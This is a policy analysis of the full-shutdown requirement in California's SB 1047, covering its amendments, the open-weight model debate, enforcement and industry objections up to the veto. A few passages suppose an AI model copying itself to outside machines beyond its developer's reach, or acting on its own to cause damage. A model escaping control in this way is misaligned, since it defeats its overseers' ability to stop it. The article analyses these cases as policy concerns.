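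A hazardous capability was a model's ability to help someone cause one of the disasters listed in the bill, if that disaster would be significantly harder to cause without such a model. The list resembled the later definition of critical harm.

A developer could make the determination before or after training. It could do so before training if the new model was on course to score lower on every relevant benchmark, and to have no greater general capability, than either a smaller model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities" or a covered model that already had a determination. Otherwise, it had to test the model after training and could make the determination then. The shutdown duty applied before training began "and until" the model had a determination. A developer could therefore build a shutdown capability, train the model, pass its own tests and remove the capability before releasing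 the model to customers.

The best argument for the clause is that a shutdown capability is a fallback in case the developer's tests miss something. In the spring versions, the duty ended once the tests found no problems, but a fallback against faulty tests is useful only after that. Removing this exemption let the clause serve as that fallback.

The exemption became easier to obtain before it was removed. The bill's 16 April text renamed it the "limited duty exemption" and made the assessment before training optional rather than mandatory. The 5 June text required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model had no hazardous capability, rather than to exclude the possibility, and specified that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty.

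There were some checks on a developer that was too generous to itself:

- It had to certify the basis for its determination under penalty of perjury.
- By June, an exemption was unreasonable, and so gave no protection, if the developer had ignored a risk or a weakness in testing that another developer of a comparable model, or a recognised standards body, had already identified.
- A developer that made an honest mistake about a model before training it could avoid liability by reporting the error within 30 days of finishing the training and ceasing to operate the model until it complied with the other duties.

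The rule on honest mistakes came closer than anything in the final bill to specifying when a developer should stop a model. It set out an event and a response, though the developer had to stop only if it wanted to keep its legal protection. The rule disappeared with the exemption on 20 June, as did a ban on starting to train a covered model while there was still an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, could use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm.

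The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave two reasons for removing the exemption. The committee found it confusing that developers were supposed to assess a model before it existed. It also quoted the Chamber of Commerce, which called this a "perpetual catch-22" because developers had to train a model to find out whether it qualified, but could not train it until they had found out. The Chamber said the bill would therefore prevent anyone from training frontier models.

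The Chamber was right that a company would struggle to assess an untrained model, but wrong about the consequence. At the time, the bill provided that a developer "may" determine before training that its model qualified for the exemption. A developer that did not could still train the model if it first put the required safeguards in place, including the shutdown capability, and it could seek the exemption again after testing. The catch-22 affected only developers that wanted to train without those safeguards.

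The committee's other, stronger reason was that the whole bill assumed models above a certain size carry an inherent risk, so it made little sense to exempt some of them completely. The committee therefore responded to the Chamber's complaint by removing the exemption instead of making it easier to claim, and every developer of a covered model had to have a shutdown capability.

A company that spent more than $100 million training a video-generation model might have had a good claim to the exemption in early June. After 20 June the bill required it to have a shutdown capability and a safety and security protocol regardless of what its tests found. The committee closed two other gaps on the same day. The old definition of a developer excluded "a computing cluster", which made the committee wonder whether OpenAI could buy a cluster, train its next model on it and claim not to be a developer.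 Most of the bill's duties also did not apply to derivative models, which included plain copies, so a company could arguably have avoided them by copying its own model to different hardware.

The Assembly abolished the exemption and narrowed the definition in the same text, which mattered to companies that publish their weights. Under the literal reading of the spring definition, the exemption had been the only way to publish a covered model without breaking the shutdown rule. Abolishing it while keeping "a person" in the definition would have come close to banning open-weight models above the threshold. Under the narrower definition, a developer that published its weights no longer needed the exemption for copies it did not control.

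### The amendments of 19 August

The California Legislature's text of 19 August fixed two remaining problems in the June definition. It changed "any of the following" to "all of the following" and added "controlled by a developer" to the second item, the covered model itself.

Under the June wording, stopping "any" of the three things counted as a full shutdown. A developer that could halt its training runs but had no way to withdraw a model from customers could have claimed to comply. This was almost certainly a drafting error, and changing "any" to "all" made the duty stricter.

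The added words about control made the duty narrower, or at least clearer. In June the limit on control applied to derivatives but not to "a covered model". The committee had said that the bill concerned only models that developers themselves control, and the text mostly achieved this, because an unmodified downloaded copy counted as a derivative. But such a copy has the same weights as the original, produced by the same 10^26 operations, so a lawyer could have argued that it was also a covered model, with no limit on who controlled it. After 19 August the limit applied to covered models too, so that argument no longer mattered.

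The requirement that developers consider the risk to critical infrastructure first appeared in the same text. Until then, the shutdown duty had been a single line requiring the developer to implement the capability. The amended text does not record who asked for this change or why. The most likely reason is that companies and public services might come to depend on a covered model, so stopping every copy at once could itself cause harm. The definition changed from "any" to "all" on the same day, though nothing in the text connects the two changes.

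For the sentence, the drafters reused a definition of critical infrastructure that had been in the bill since at least April, where it described the targets of the cyberattacks that the bill was meant to prevent. This probably explains why the sentence protects only infrastructure whose loss would be felt "in the state". A Californian law against catastrophic attacks could reasonably focus on harm to California, but a shutdown would affect a model's users everywhere.

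The $10 million threshold for fine-tuning also dates from 19 August. The boundary between adapting a model and making a new one had already moved twice:

- In April, no amount of fine-tuning turned a derivative into a new model.
- On 5 June, the Assembly excluded from the category of derivatives any model that somebody had fine-tuned with more than 25 per cent of the computation used to train the original.
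- On 20 June, it replaced the percentage with a fixed 3×10^25 operations.
- On 19 August, it added the condition that this computation cost more than $10 million.

If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3×10^25 operations cost about $30 million, so the new condition would have excluded nobody at that price. Its purpose must have been to give companies that build on other people's models a spending minimum of their own as computing prices fell. Without it, once computing was a tenth of the price, a company could have become a developer by spending $3 million, while the company that trained the original model was protected by a $100 million minimum that changed only with inflation.

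The amended text does not name anyone who asked for the threshold either, but the threshold would have benefited small companies adapting open-weight models. The amendments of 22 August did not correct the apparent mistake about cheap fine-tunes or further change the definition of a full shutdown.

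## Would the requirement have restricted open-weight models?

Under the final bill, a developer could have published the weights of a covered model without being able to shut down the copies that other people downloaded. Many critics believed otherwise. Their objections mixed together three claims about the shutdown clause:

- published models would have to contain a built-in off switch;
- a developer that could not recall downloaded copies could not lawfully publish weights at all;
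- people would stop building on published models if somebody else might shut them down.

The accuracy of each claim depends partly on when it was made. The best-known objections appeared in the first days of August 2024, when the bill still contained the loosely worded definition of 20 June. The Assembly corrected the definition on 19 August.

### An off switch inside the model

The idea of a built-in switch was circulating by May. A coalition of the bill's opponents wrote to the Senate Appropriations Committee that developers "must build full shutdown capabilities into their models" (letter published by the software trade association SIIA, 2024). The California Chamber of Commerce repeated the sentence almost word for word in June.

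Criticism of the requirement reached a wider audience on 6 August, when the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in Fortune that the bill required every model above the threshold to include a "kill switch", a mechanism for shutting the program down at any time (*'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill…*, 2024). The next day Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Wiener that developers would have to "add kill switches to their AI systems" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

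The bill let developers choose how to shut a model down. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can stop it by stopping the servers, without changing the model. Published weights are only numbers and do nothing until a program reads them. An off switch for a downloaded model would work only if the downloader chose to leave it in place, because it would have to be in that program, which the downloader can replace, or in the model's trained behaviour, which the downloader can change by fine-tuning.

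The claim had some basis in the bill's spring text, which, read literally, covered copies on other people's computers. The Assembly had removed that wording by the time Li and Lofgren wrote.

In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told the open-source community that it could "rest easy", but this reassurance addressed only the claim about built-in switches. The committee's wording left room for argument about whether a developer could publish weights without breaking the shutdown rule.

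The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, objected on security grounds. Its letter to Wiener of 2 August, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), compares kill switches to backdoors in encryption, which hackers can use as easily as regulators can. This worry is fair for a remote switch on a customer's machines, which gives an attacker a new way in. It is much weaker for the developer's own servers, where an intruder with administrator access could already stop the model.

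The firm also argued that every model would need a shutdown capability, because nobody can know before training whether a model will be covered. But the threshold depended on the amount of computation and what it cost when training began, and a company about to spend $100 million on a training run has planned for both. At most, a developer just under the threshold might have built the capability as a precaution.

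### Publishing weights that nobody can recall

If a law requires a developer to be able to stop every copy of a model, and publishing the weights makes that impossible, then publishing them breaks the law. The claim that the clause would ban open-weight models rested on this reasoning, so it did not depend on the law mentioning open models or requiring a built-in switch. In June, MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, a newsletter on state legislation, reported the worry that only closed models could comply. The startup investor Y Combinator wrote that the kill switch and the safety evaluations "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". Wiener quoted that line in his reply of 1 July, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), and called the claim of a ban false.

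Wiener's account of the shutdown requirement hardly changed all year. He wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (May 2024) that it applied only while a model was in the developer's possession, and called it "more friendly to open source developers than closed source developers". In the July letter he wrote that he had always intended this limit, and that the recent amendments had made it "crystal clear".

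In May, though, the clause he described was narrower than the printed one, which still referred to computers held by "a person". A company accused of breaking that version could have cited his letter in its defence, but California courts generally give little weight to one legislator's account of what a bill means.

The June amendments did not make the point entirely clear either. The best textual argument from any opponent came from Andreessen Horowitz, which noted that the amendments referred to "a covered model" without specifying who controlled it, and concluded that the shutdown duty extended to covered models outside the developer's control.

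The argument still had weaknesses. The requirement covered derivatives, which included unmodified copies, only if the developer controlled them. If a stranger's unmodified copy also counted as "a covered model", that limit would have had no effect on the most common kind of downloaded copy.

The other weakness is that, under the June wording, stopping "any" of the three listed items was enough. Anyone who read "a covered model" strictly had to read "any" strictly too, and on that reading publishing weights did not violate the shutdown requirement.

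A court would probably have sided with Wiener, but the text was less clear than he claimed. On 11 August he told Lofgren, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), that the bill was "clear" that the shutdown duty ended once a developer open-sourced a model. Eight days later the Assembly added "controlled by a developer" to the item Andreessen Horowitz had singled out.

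*Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a Brookings commentary published two days before the veto, lists four claims about the bill that it considers misleading. It calls the question of whether Li misrepresented the clause "more ambiguous" than the other three, for the same reason that Andreessen Horowitz gave, and notes that the final amendments removed the ambiguity.

Brookings wrongly describes the earlier versions as unambiguously requiring developer control, which the spring text did not. It also wrongly attributes to Li the argument about a ban, that the clause would kill open-source AI because developers cannot control models after release. In Fortune, Li argued instead that people would be afraid to build on the models.

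After 19 August, the definition of full shutdown no longer supported the claim that the requirement banned open-weight models. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* correctly treated other people's copies as outside the requirement.

### Building on a model that someone else can stop

Li wrote that developers would be much more hesitant to write code and collaborate if they feared that the programs they downloaded and built on would be deleted. She added that a kill switch would set back students and academic researchers who study open-weight models. Lofgren argued that entrepreneurs would not base their products on a model whose developer could "pull the plug" whenever it liked. Carnegie Endowment (2024) also reported Li's objection as a concern that people would avoid models that a shutdown could disable.

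SB 1047 gave companies no power to shut down a competitor's work. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, went further than Li or Lofgren and warned that nobody would develop open-source AI "as competitors could shut down their work". The closest case would be a startup competing with the company whose published model it uses, but that company could not have shut down the startup's copy, because developers cannot reach weights that others have downloaded.

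By contrast, a developer can cut off a business that rents access to its model over the internet. But it could do so without SB 1047, and entrepreneurs build on such services anyway. The bill might have made these services slightly more predictable, since the developer would have had to publish a redacted safety and security protocol describing when it would carry out a full shutdown.

Li's word "deleted" does not fit the definition of a full shutdown, which required only that a model stop operating. The word may have come from the bill's enforcement provisions. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill as it stood in June let a court order a full shutdown or the deletion of a model and its weights, though only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Andreessen Horowitz concluded that startups could suddenly lose access to a model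 if the Attorney General obtained such an order.

This is a better argument for deterrence than the one about kill switches, because the startup would lose the model through a decision that neither it nor the developer had made. It still applies mainly to rented access, since an order against the developer would not remove the weights from the machines of people who had already downloaded them. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the sponsors, explains that the August amendments removed shutdown and deletion from the listed remedies, although courts could still issue injunctions.

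The fear of losing a copy had its strongest legal basis in the case of a licensed copy on a customer's own machines, which neither Li nor Lofgren raised. The bill did not define "controlled", so the shutdown duty might have covered such copies. Wiener wrote of "possession" in all three of his letters, which suggests that he did not intend the duty to cover them.

In 2024 the deterrent effect would have been small in any case, because no published model was covered. Andreessen Horowitz counted Meta's Llama 3.1 405B among the few models trained with more than 3×10^25 operations, but Llama was still below the 10^26 threshold for covering a new model. The firm treated 3×10^25 as a general threshold, when it applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. Li acknowledged that academic models fell below the threshold, but she was concerned that universities might reach it if they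 received more public investment.

### What a publisher would still have had to answer for

The words "controlled by the developer" limit some duties in the California Legislature's enrolled text and are missing from others.

| Developer's duty | Derivatives it covers |
|---|---|
| Protect against theft and misuse | Those the developer controls |
| Be able to carry out a full shutdown | Those the developer controls |
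| Report safety incidents | Those the developer controls |
| Take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks | All |
| Take reasonable care to install safeguards before release | All |
| Take reasonable care to make a model's actions traceable to it | All, as far as reasonably possible |
| Not release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | All |

Suppose Alder, the company in the earlier example, publishes its model. A stranger strips out the safeguards and uses the model to help make a weapon that kills hundreds of people. Alder has not broken the shutdown rule, but the state could still ask whether it took reasonable care before publishing. The definition of critical harm excludes harms that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model did not cause or materially enable, so these deaths would count if publishing the model materially enabled them.

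Alder's tests would have had to account for changes made after training, and the bill's list of such changes includes removing safeguards. Alder therefore could not have relied only on the safeguards it had installed. Brookings reported that a committed person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and concluded that a jury might well find it careless to release a dangerous model without restriction.

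A company selling access to the same model would have been in a stronger position, because a court assessing reasonable care could have considered its ability to filter requests, close accounts and withdraw the model if something went wrong. A publisher can do none of this for copies that others have downloaded, so its tests have to be right before release. The bill would have left developers free to publish models they could reasonably show to be safe. However, a model with dangerous capabilities might have been lawful to sell behind filters but not to publish.

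*What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page on the website of the bill's supporters, explained that a developer could open-source any covered model if it ran safety tests and reasonably determined that the model lacked specific, highly hazardous capabilities. That condition would have restricted open-weight models, but it was separate from the shutdown requirement.

Some prominent defenders of open models focused on these duties. On 5 June, in The Batch (2024), the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed shutdown capability among the bill's requirements, but he directed his criticism at the "hazardous capability" designation, which the Assembly dropped two weeks later. Mozilla (2024) published a letter, dated 8 August, that accepted that safety was a shared responsibility and asked for that responsibility to be divided in a tailored and proportionate way.

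Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed the bill since February, made the fullest case against the August text in *SB 1047 is Amended*, an issue of his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Shutdown was not among his objections. He argued that developers would have to take care over fine-tunes made by strangers, and that the bill ignored that the steps needed to prevent misuse might make a model worse. He feared that courts would end up imposing something close to strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, especially on publishers of open models.

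Ball's claim of strict liability goes beyond the bill's text. Section 22606(b) told courts to consider the quality of a developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with similar companies' protocols, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. A developer that did well on all four would have had a good defence. Ball also listed "providing precise instructions" for a cyberattack as a critical harm in itself, but the bill required that mass casualties or $500 million of damage result. His concern about uncertainty was better founded, since a jury would judge a developer's care after a catastrophe, with no established standard for how much testing an open release needs.

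Ball also objected to the yearly statement to the Attorney General, in which a developer had to assess the risk that its safety plan was insufficient. He thought this would force publishers of open models to admit that their models were less secure. Section 22603(f) required the statement for as long as the covered model remained in public use. Unlike a company that sells its model, a publisher cannot retire an open model that strangers are running, so its yearly statements might never have ended unless a court read the limit on control into this provision.

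Supporters had two replies on liability. One was that the bill excluded harms to which the model made no real difference. Calvin explained that a developer would not be responsible if the attacker could just as easily have made a dangerous model from scratch. This argument helps the publisher of a small model more than the publisher of a covered one, because very few attackers can spend $100 million on training. A covered model's publisher would more often have had to argue that the attacker could have used another published model, or no model at all.

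The other reply, made by both Wiener and Brookings, was that ordinary negligence law already requires reasonable care, so the bill's effect on open models matters only where negligence law would not have led to the same result. Andreessen Horowitz countered that contracts between software companies and their users normally limit negligence claims. But the victims of a cyberattack or a weapon have usually signed no contract with the developer, so the firm's point is weakest for the disasters the bill was about. The bill would still have gone beyond negligence law by requiring a public protocol and an outside audit, and by giving the Attorney General a specific statute to enforce. A company deciding whether to publish its weights could reasonably have counted those as new risks.

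### Copies beyond the developer's control

The requirement applied only to models under the developer's control. This limit reassured open-source developers, but it also invites the criticism that the clause was too narrow. Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), a guide from an advocacy group that supported the bill, explains that the limit "exempts most open-source models". Anyone who thinks a future model might be dangerous enough to need an emergency shutdown would consider that a large exemption. The people most likely to misuse a model could download it, and the developer would not be required to have a way to stop them.

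If an open-weight model were found, months after release, to give working help with a pathogen, a full shutdown would stop the copies on the developer's own servers, where filters and account checks make misuse hardest. The developer's paying customers would lose their service, but someone trying to make the pathogen could still use a downloaded copy.

The same gap arises if a model is stolen or copies itself to outside machines. On the most natural reading of "controlled", the shutdown duty would not extend to a copy running elsewhere without the developer's consent. This is a problem because the best reason for the clause was the fear of losing control of a model. A developer could have used the shutdown capability before an escape, or to stop the copies left behind, but not to stop the escaped copy.

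The obvious defence of the narrower duty is that no law can enable a developer to recall a file from someone else's computer, so a wider duty would have amounted to a ban on publishing covered models, including harmless ones. A legislature that wanted such a ban could write one openly and decide which models it should apply to.

The criticism is stronger against the shutdown clause than against the bill as a whole, because other provisions addressed part of the problem. The duty to secure weights was meant to prevent theft, and the rule against releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk was meant to keep dangerous weights private. The cluster operators' shutdown duty might also have covered a few stolen or downloaded copies.

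The bill would have done little if a developer discovered a danger after publishing a model's weights. The rule on unreasonable risk would presumably have required the developer to stop distributing the weights, but people could have kept sharing copies they already had. The developer would not have had to warn people who had downloaded the model. The shutdown capability was meant to be a fallback in case pre-release tests missed something. For published models, where a missed danger is hardest to undo, the bill relied almost entirely on those tests.

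## How would the requirement have been enforced, and what did AI companies object to?

A company that ran its model only on its own servers could easily have complied with the shutdown requirement, but outsiders would have struggled to verify that it had. SB 1047 relied on documents, auditors and employees for evidence of compliance. It gave no state agency the power to order a shutdown, and the Attorney General would have had to go to court over any violation.

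### Evidence that the capability existed

The earliest public evidence would have been the safety and security protocol. A developer would have had to publish a redacted copy before it began training and send that copy to the Attorney General. The California Legislature's enrolled text required the protocol to explain in detail how the developer would meet its obligations and when it would carry out a shutdown. The protocol also had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it, so a bare promise that the company could stop its model would not have been enough.

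The developer could black out passages in the published version to protect public safety, trade secrets or confidential information. A company might have argued that publishing its exact shutdown conditions would help an attacker avoid triggering them. The Attorney General could still ask for the full version.

Each year, the chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign a statement that the company was complying. The statement had to describe how the officer had checked this, including the documents they had read and any tests that supported their conclusion. If the shutdown procedure had not been tested, the officer would have had to cite other evidence. The first statement was due 30 days after the developer released the model or began using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, so officers would not have had to certify compliance for a model still in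 training.

The final bill also required the developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2026. The auditor had to list any failures to comply, and the developer had to publish a redacted copy of the report. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June version would have required a developer to get a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a model, starting in 2028. The final version would have started audits two years earlier, but a bad report would not in itself have blocked a release.

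Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, which the bill defined to include the "critical failure of technical or administrative controls". A developer that tried and failed to shut a model down would probably have had to report the failure, provided that it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. This rule would not have revealed faults in a shutdown mechanism that nobody had tried to use.

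Employees would have been the most likely source of information about a missing shutdown capability, because the people who run a company's servers know what they can turn off. Under the bill, if employees had reasonable cause to believe that their company was violating its duties, including the shutdown requirement, the company could not have stopped them from telling the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punished them for doing so. Developers would also have had to provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

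The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) describes the kind of case supporters had in mind. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, alleged that in 2022 Microsoft had given a few thousand users in India access to an early OpenAI model without approval. He believed the bill would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly.

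None of these provisions required a developer to demonstrate a shutdown or practise one. The Government Operations Agency was to write binding regulations for auditors, and it could have used them to require auditors to watch a shutdown test.

The Attorney General would have known much less about operators of computing clusters, who had their own shutdown duty, than about developers. Operators had to write down their policies, keep records for seven years and hand them over on request, but they did not have to publish a protocol, hire an auditor or sign a yearly statement. The whistleblower section covered employees of developers and of their contractors, so it would have protected a cloud company's staff only if the company counted as a developer's contractor.

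### Injunctions and penalties

Section 22606 would have let the Attorney General sue over any violation. Customers and members of the public could not have sued under the bill, but they would have kept any rights they had under other laws.

If a developer had no shutdown capability, the Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. The court might have told the developer to build the capability, or to pause training until it had. Calvin explains that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the Attorney General would have needed to show more than that the capability was missing.

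It would have been harder for the Attorney General to get a court to order an actual shutdown. A developer that declined to use its shutdown capability would not have violated the shutdown clause, so the Attorney General would have had to show that the developer had ignored its own protocol or was offering a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Civil penalties against developers would have been available only for violations in 2026 or later that caused death, bodily harm, damage to property or theft, or that constituted "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". A violation that injured one person would have been enough, even though that harm is much smaller than a critical harm.

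The maximum penalty was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 per cent for any later one. The calculation used average cloud prices at the time of training and excluded salaries.

Suppose a developer spends $150 million on computing power to train a model and never builds a switch that can stop every copy. A fault causes the model to start deleting customers' files, and the company takes three days to stop all the copies. The Attorney General could seek up to $15 million. If the company still had no switch when something similar happened a year later, the maximum for the second violation would be $45 million. In each case, the Attorney General would have to prove that the missing switch caused some of the damage. A switch would probably have saved the files deleted on the third day, but not those deleted in the first few minutes.

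These penalties are modest for a company that can spend $150 million on one training run. The bill also allowed punitive damages and monetary damages with no upper limit, which could have cost far more than the penalty after a disaster. A developer could not use a contract to pass its liability under the bill on to its customers.

A company without a full shutdown capability would have broken the law, but it would not have owed a civil penalty if nothing had gone wrong. The Attorney General could have sought an injunction and legal costs, and an auditor's report might have embarrassed the company. The Attorney General could perhaps have argued that running a very dangerous model without the capability was itself a threat to public safety, but this would have been difficult if the model had passed its tests. The capability was a precaution against rare emergencies, so a developer that never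 expected an emergency had little financial reason to build it.

For cluster operators, the maximum penalty was $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for each later one and $10 million in total for related violations, whether or not any harm had occurred. A cloud company that had no way to cut off a customer large enough to trigger the duty could therefore have been fined immediately, while a developer with no way to shut down its model could not. A $50,000 fine would have been 0.05 per cent of the $100 million that such a customer might be spending.

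### What the companies and trade groups wrote

The companies that would have had to build the shutdown capability said little against the requirement. Anthropic made the most detailed proposals of any developer. In a letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if the legislature made a long list of changes, but removing the developer's shutdown duty was not among them.

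Anthropic objected mainly that the state could sue for large penalties before a model had harmed anyone. It argued that AI safety was too new for the law to prescribe good practice. It said its executives had spent months writing a safety policy, and the first product launch under that policy still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic wanted the state to act before harm only when a company failed to write, publish or follow a safety protocol or made materially false statements about one, or when a catastrophic risk was imminent. Companies would decide what their protocols contained.

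Anthropic's proposal would have weakened the shutdown requirement considerably, although Anthropic did not mention that effect. If a company had no way to shut down its model and its protocol did not promise one, the state could not have acted until a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. Anthropic's reasoning is also less persuasive for shutdown than for testing. Experts disagreed about how to test a model for dangerous abilities, so a legal standard might have required the wrong tests. The shutdown clause let the developer choose the method, and it is fairly easy to determine whether a company can shut down its own model.

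Anthropic also asked the legislature to delete the section on computing clusters, because it duplicated federal requirements to identify customers. That section contained the operators' shutdown duty, which Anthropic did not discuss.

After the August amendments, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It thought the burden was manageable for companies like itself. Its remaining concerns included audits, injunctions, reporting deadlines and whistleblower rules, but it did not mention shutdown.

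OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on the same day and did not mention shutdown either. It argued that the federal government should regulate risks to national security and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly right, although OpenAI did object to state agencies enforcing safety protocols. It did not argue that any duty on developers was unworkable.

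Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Google claimed that California would become one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup. Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, objected to having to meet "standards that don't exist" and to obligations on open-source providers that he considered unrealistic, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. These complaints are about testing and liability, though either company may have raised shutdown elsewhere in its letters.

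In August, three national business groups asked Newsom to veto the bill without mentioning the shutdown requirement. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote about small businesses and the risk of duplicating federal work. SIIA and CTA (2024), which represent software and consumer technology companies, argued that nobody could anticipate every misuse of a model. SIIA had signed an earlier coalition letter that did object to the shutdown requirement.

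The California Chamber of Commerce organised that coalition. In its letter of 26 March, CalChamber (2024) and seven other trade groups objected to requiring developers to build shutdown capabilities into their models. They also argued that it was unclear who "operates" a computing cluster. It could be the owner of the machines, the owner of the software that manages them, or the customer who controls a rented portion. The objection was fair, because the answer determined which company had to be able to cut off the power or the service. The legislature never defined the word. It most naturally means whoever can stop the machines, but that might be two companies.

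The legislature also did not define "promptly". Neither the trade groups nor Andreessen Horowitz objected to this, although Andreessen Horowitz's letter of 2 August had a section on vague terms. The firm's examples were "artificial intelligence" and "reasonable assurance".

Andreessen Horowitz objected that the shutdown duty began before training. It argued that American law normally regulates a technology when it reaches consumers, and that even strict product liability applies only to companies that sell or distribute a product. SB 1047 would have applied to a model that its developer never sold. One possible answer, based on Wiener's reasons for the bill, is that a model acting on its own could do damage from inside the laboratory. The duty was also lighter before training because there was no finished model yet. A developer needed only a way to end the training run and a working plan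 for stopping the copies it would make later.

The firm said that developers would face a "Hobson's choice" between adding a switch that hackers could exploit and paying large penalties for not having one, and that many would leave California instead. Wiener had already argued that leaving would not help, because the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state. The enrolled text does not include that condition, but it does not exempt companies elsewhere either. Moving to avoid building a switch would be a strange decision anyway, because the switch would cost little for a developer that runs its own servers.

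The cloud companies objected mainly through trade groups. On 23 August, CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024) told Assembly members that the identity checks and the kill switch violated customers' privacy and security, and that customers might leave American cloud providers as a result. The privacy complaint applies to the identity checks, which would have required operators to collect payment details and internet addresses. As a concession, the bill would have let operators ask corporate customers for company contact details instead of an individual's.

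The complaint is much weaker for the shutdown capability. Any cloud company can already turn off a customer's machines, for instance when the customer stops paying, so moving abroad would not remove that risk. The clause on operators did not require them to cut anyone off.

CalChamber's account of the clause was also out of date. The trade groups had largely reused a paragraph from their spring letters. CalChamber quoted the bill as referring to whether a customer intended to "deploy" a covered model, but by then the bill referred only to training. It described a switch for use "in the event of an emergency", a phrase the Assembly had removed in June. It also assigned the switch to "the developer" in a passage about cloud companies.

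### What the August amendments changed

The Assembly adopted many of Anthropic's proposals in August. Wiener said he made the changes partly at the company's request, according to SC Media. Several of the changes affected how the state could enforce the shutdown requirement.

| Objection | Raised by | After the August amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties when nobody had suffered harm | Anthropic | Ended for developers unless there was an imminent risk or threat |
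| Compliance certificates under penalty of perjury | Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz | Replaced with statements of compliance |
| Court orders to delete a model | Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz | No longer listed, but injunctions remained |
| Court orders for a full shutdown | Andreessen Horowitz | No longer listed, but injunctions remained |
| A new state regulator, the Frontier Model Division | Anthropic | Abolished, with its main tasks moved to the Government Operations Agency |
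| Incident reports within 72 hours | Anthropic | Kept |
| A shutdown capability before training | Andreessen Horowitz | Kept |
| Duties on cluster operators | Anthropic, CalChamber | Kept |

The most important change was to the penalties. As the bill stood in June, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a developer could be fined up to 10 per cent of its development costs, excluding labour, for any first violation. Failing to build a shutdown capability would have counted as a violation even if the model never hurt anyone. The committee said the remedies that required harm or an imminent threat were injunctions and shutdown orders.

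The August text reversed this. It required harm or an imminent threat for penalties and subjected injunctions only to courts' ordinary rules. This largely removed Andreessen Horowitz's "Hobson's choice", because a developer would no longer pay a penalty just for lacking a switch. It also left the injunction as the state's only real way to make a developer build a switch before anything went wrong.

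Anthropic told Newsom that the Attorney General could still use injunctions to enforce the entire bill before any harm had occurred, which it called "a vector for overreach". The concern is understandable for most of the bill, since a court might have had to decide whether a company's tests were careful enough. Ordering a company to build a shutdown capability would have required much less judgement.

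Anthropic had also suggested "full securing" as a compromise on court-ordered deletion. A developer would delete all but a few copies of the weights and store those under strict security. The Assembly instead removed deletion from the list of remedies. Full securing would have suited the shutdown requirement well, because it would have taken a dangerous model out of use while preserving it for study.

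The amendments would have made court orders less likely to cut customers off from a model they depended on, and would have required developers to consider the effects on critical infrastructure when shutting a model down. They gave ordinary businesses no right to notice or compensation, so a business's protection would have depended on its contract with the developer.

The deadline for incident reports did not change. Anthropic had asked for 15 days, because a shorter deadline could distract the people dealing with the emergency. This worry is reasonable if the engineers writing the report are also trying to shut a model down. But the bill did not specify what a report had to contain, so a short first notice might have been enough.

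In his July letter to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, Wiener called the phrase "kill switch" "evocative but misleading" and listed shutdown among "basic safety precautions". He also wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. That was wrong in July, when penalties did not depend on harm. It would also have been too narrow a description of the final bill, which allowed injunctions without a catastrophe and penalties when the harm was quite small.

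His argument for making safety duties compulsory was stronger. The Markup reports that he told legislators nobody knew who would run the AI companies in five years, or what profit pressures they would face. This argument applies well to the shutdown capability. A company that can easily stop its model today might lose that ability as it spreads copies across many data centres and customers, and it would have little commercial reason to spend money preserving it. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the sponsors, thought the real issue was that technology companies were not used to liability.

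The amendments did not satisfy the bill's main opponents. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called them "window dressing". CalChamber acknowledged the changes on perjury and the timing of some duties, but said that most of its core concerns remained. On 6 September, CalChamber (2024) and 13 other business groups asked Newsom for a veto and still listed "kill switches and full shutdown mandates" among their reasons.

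## Why did Governor Newsom veto the bill, and did the shutdown clause matter?

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected to the way the bill chose which models to regulate, and he wanted more evidence before the state wrote rules. The message does not mention shutdown or open source. If the shutdown clause contributed to the veto, it probably did so indirectly, through the fear that the bill would harm open-source AI, a fear Newsom had voiced in public twelve days earlier.

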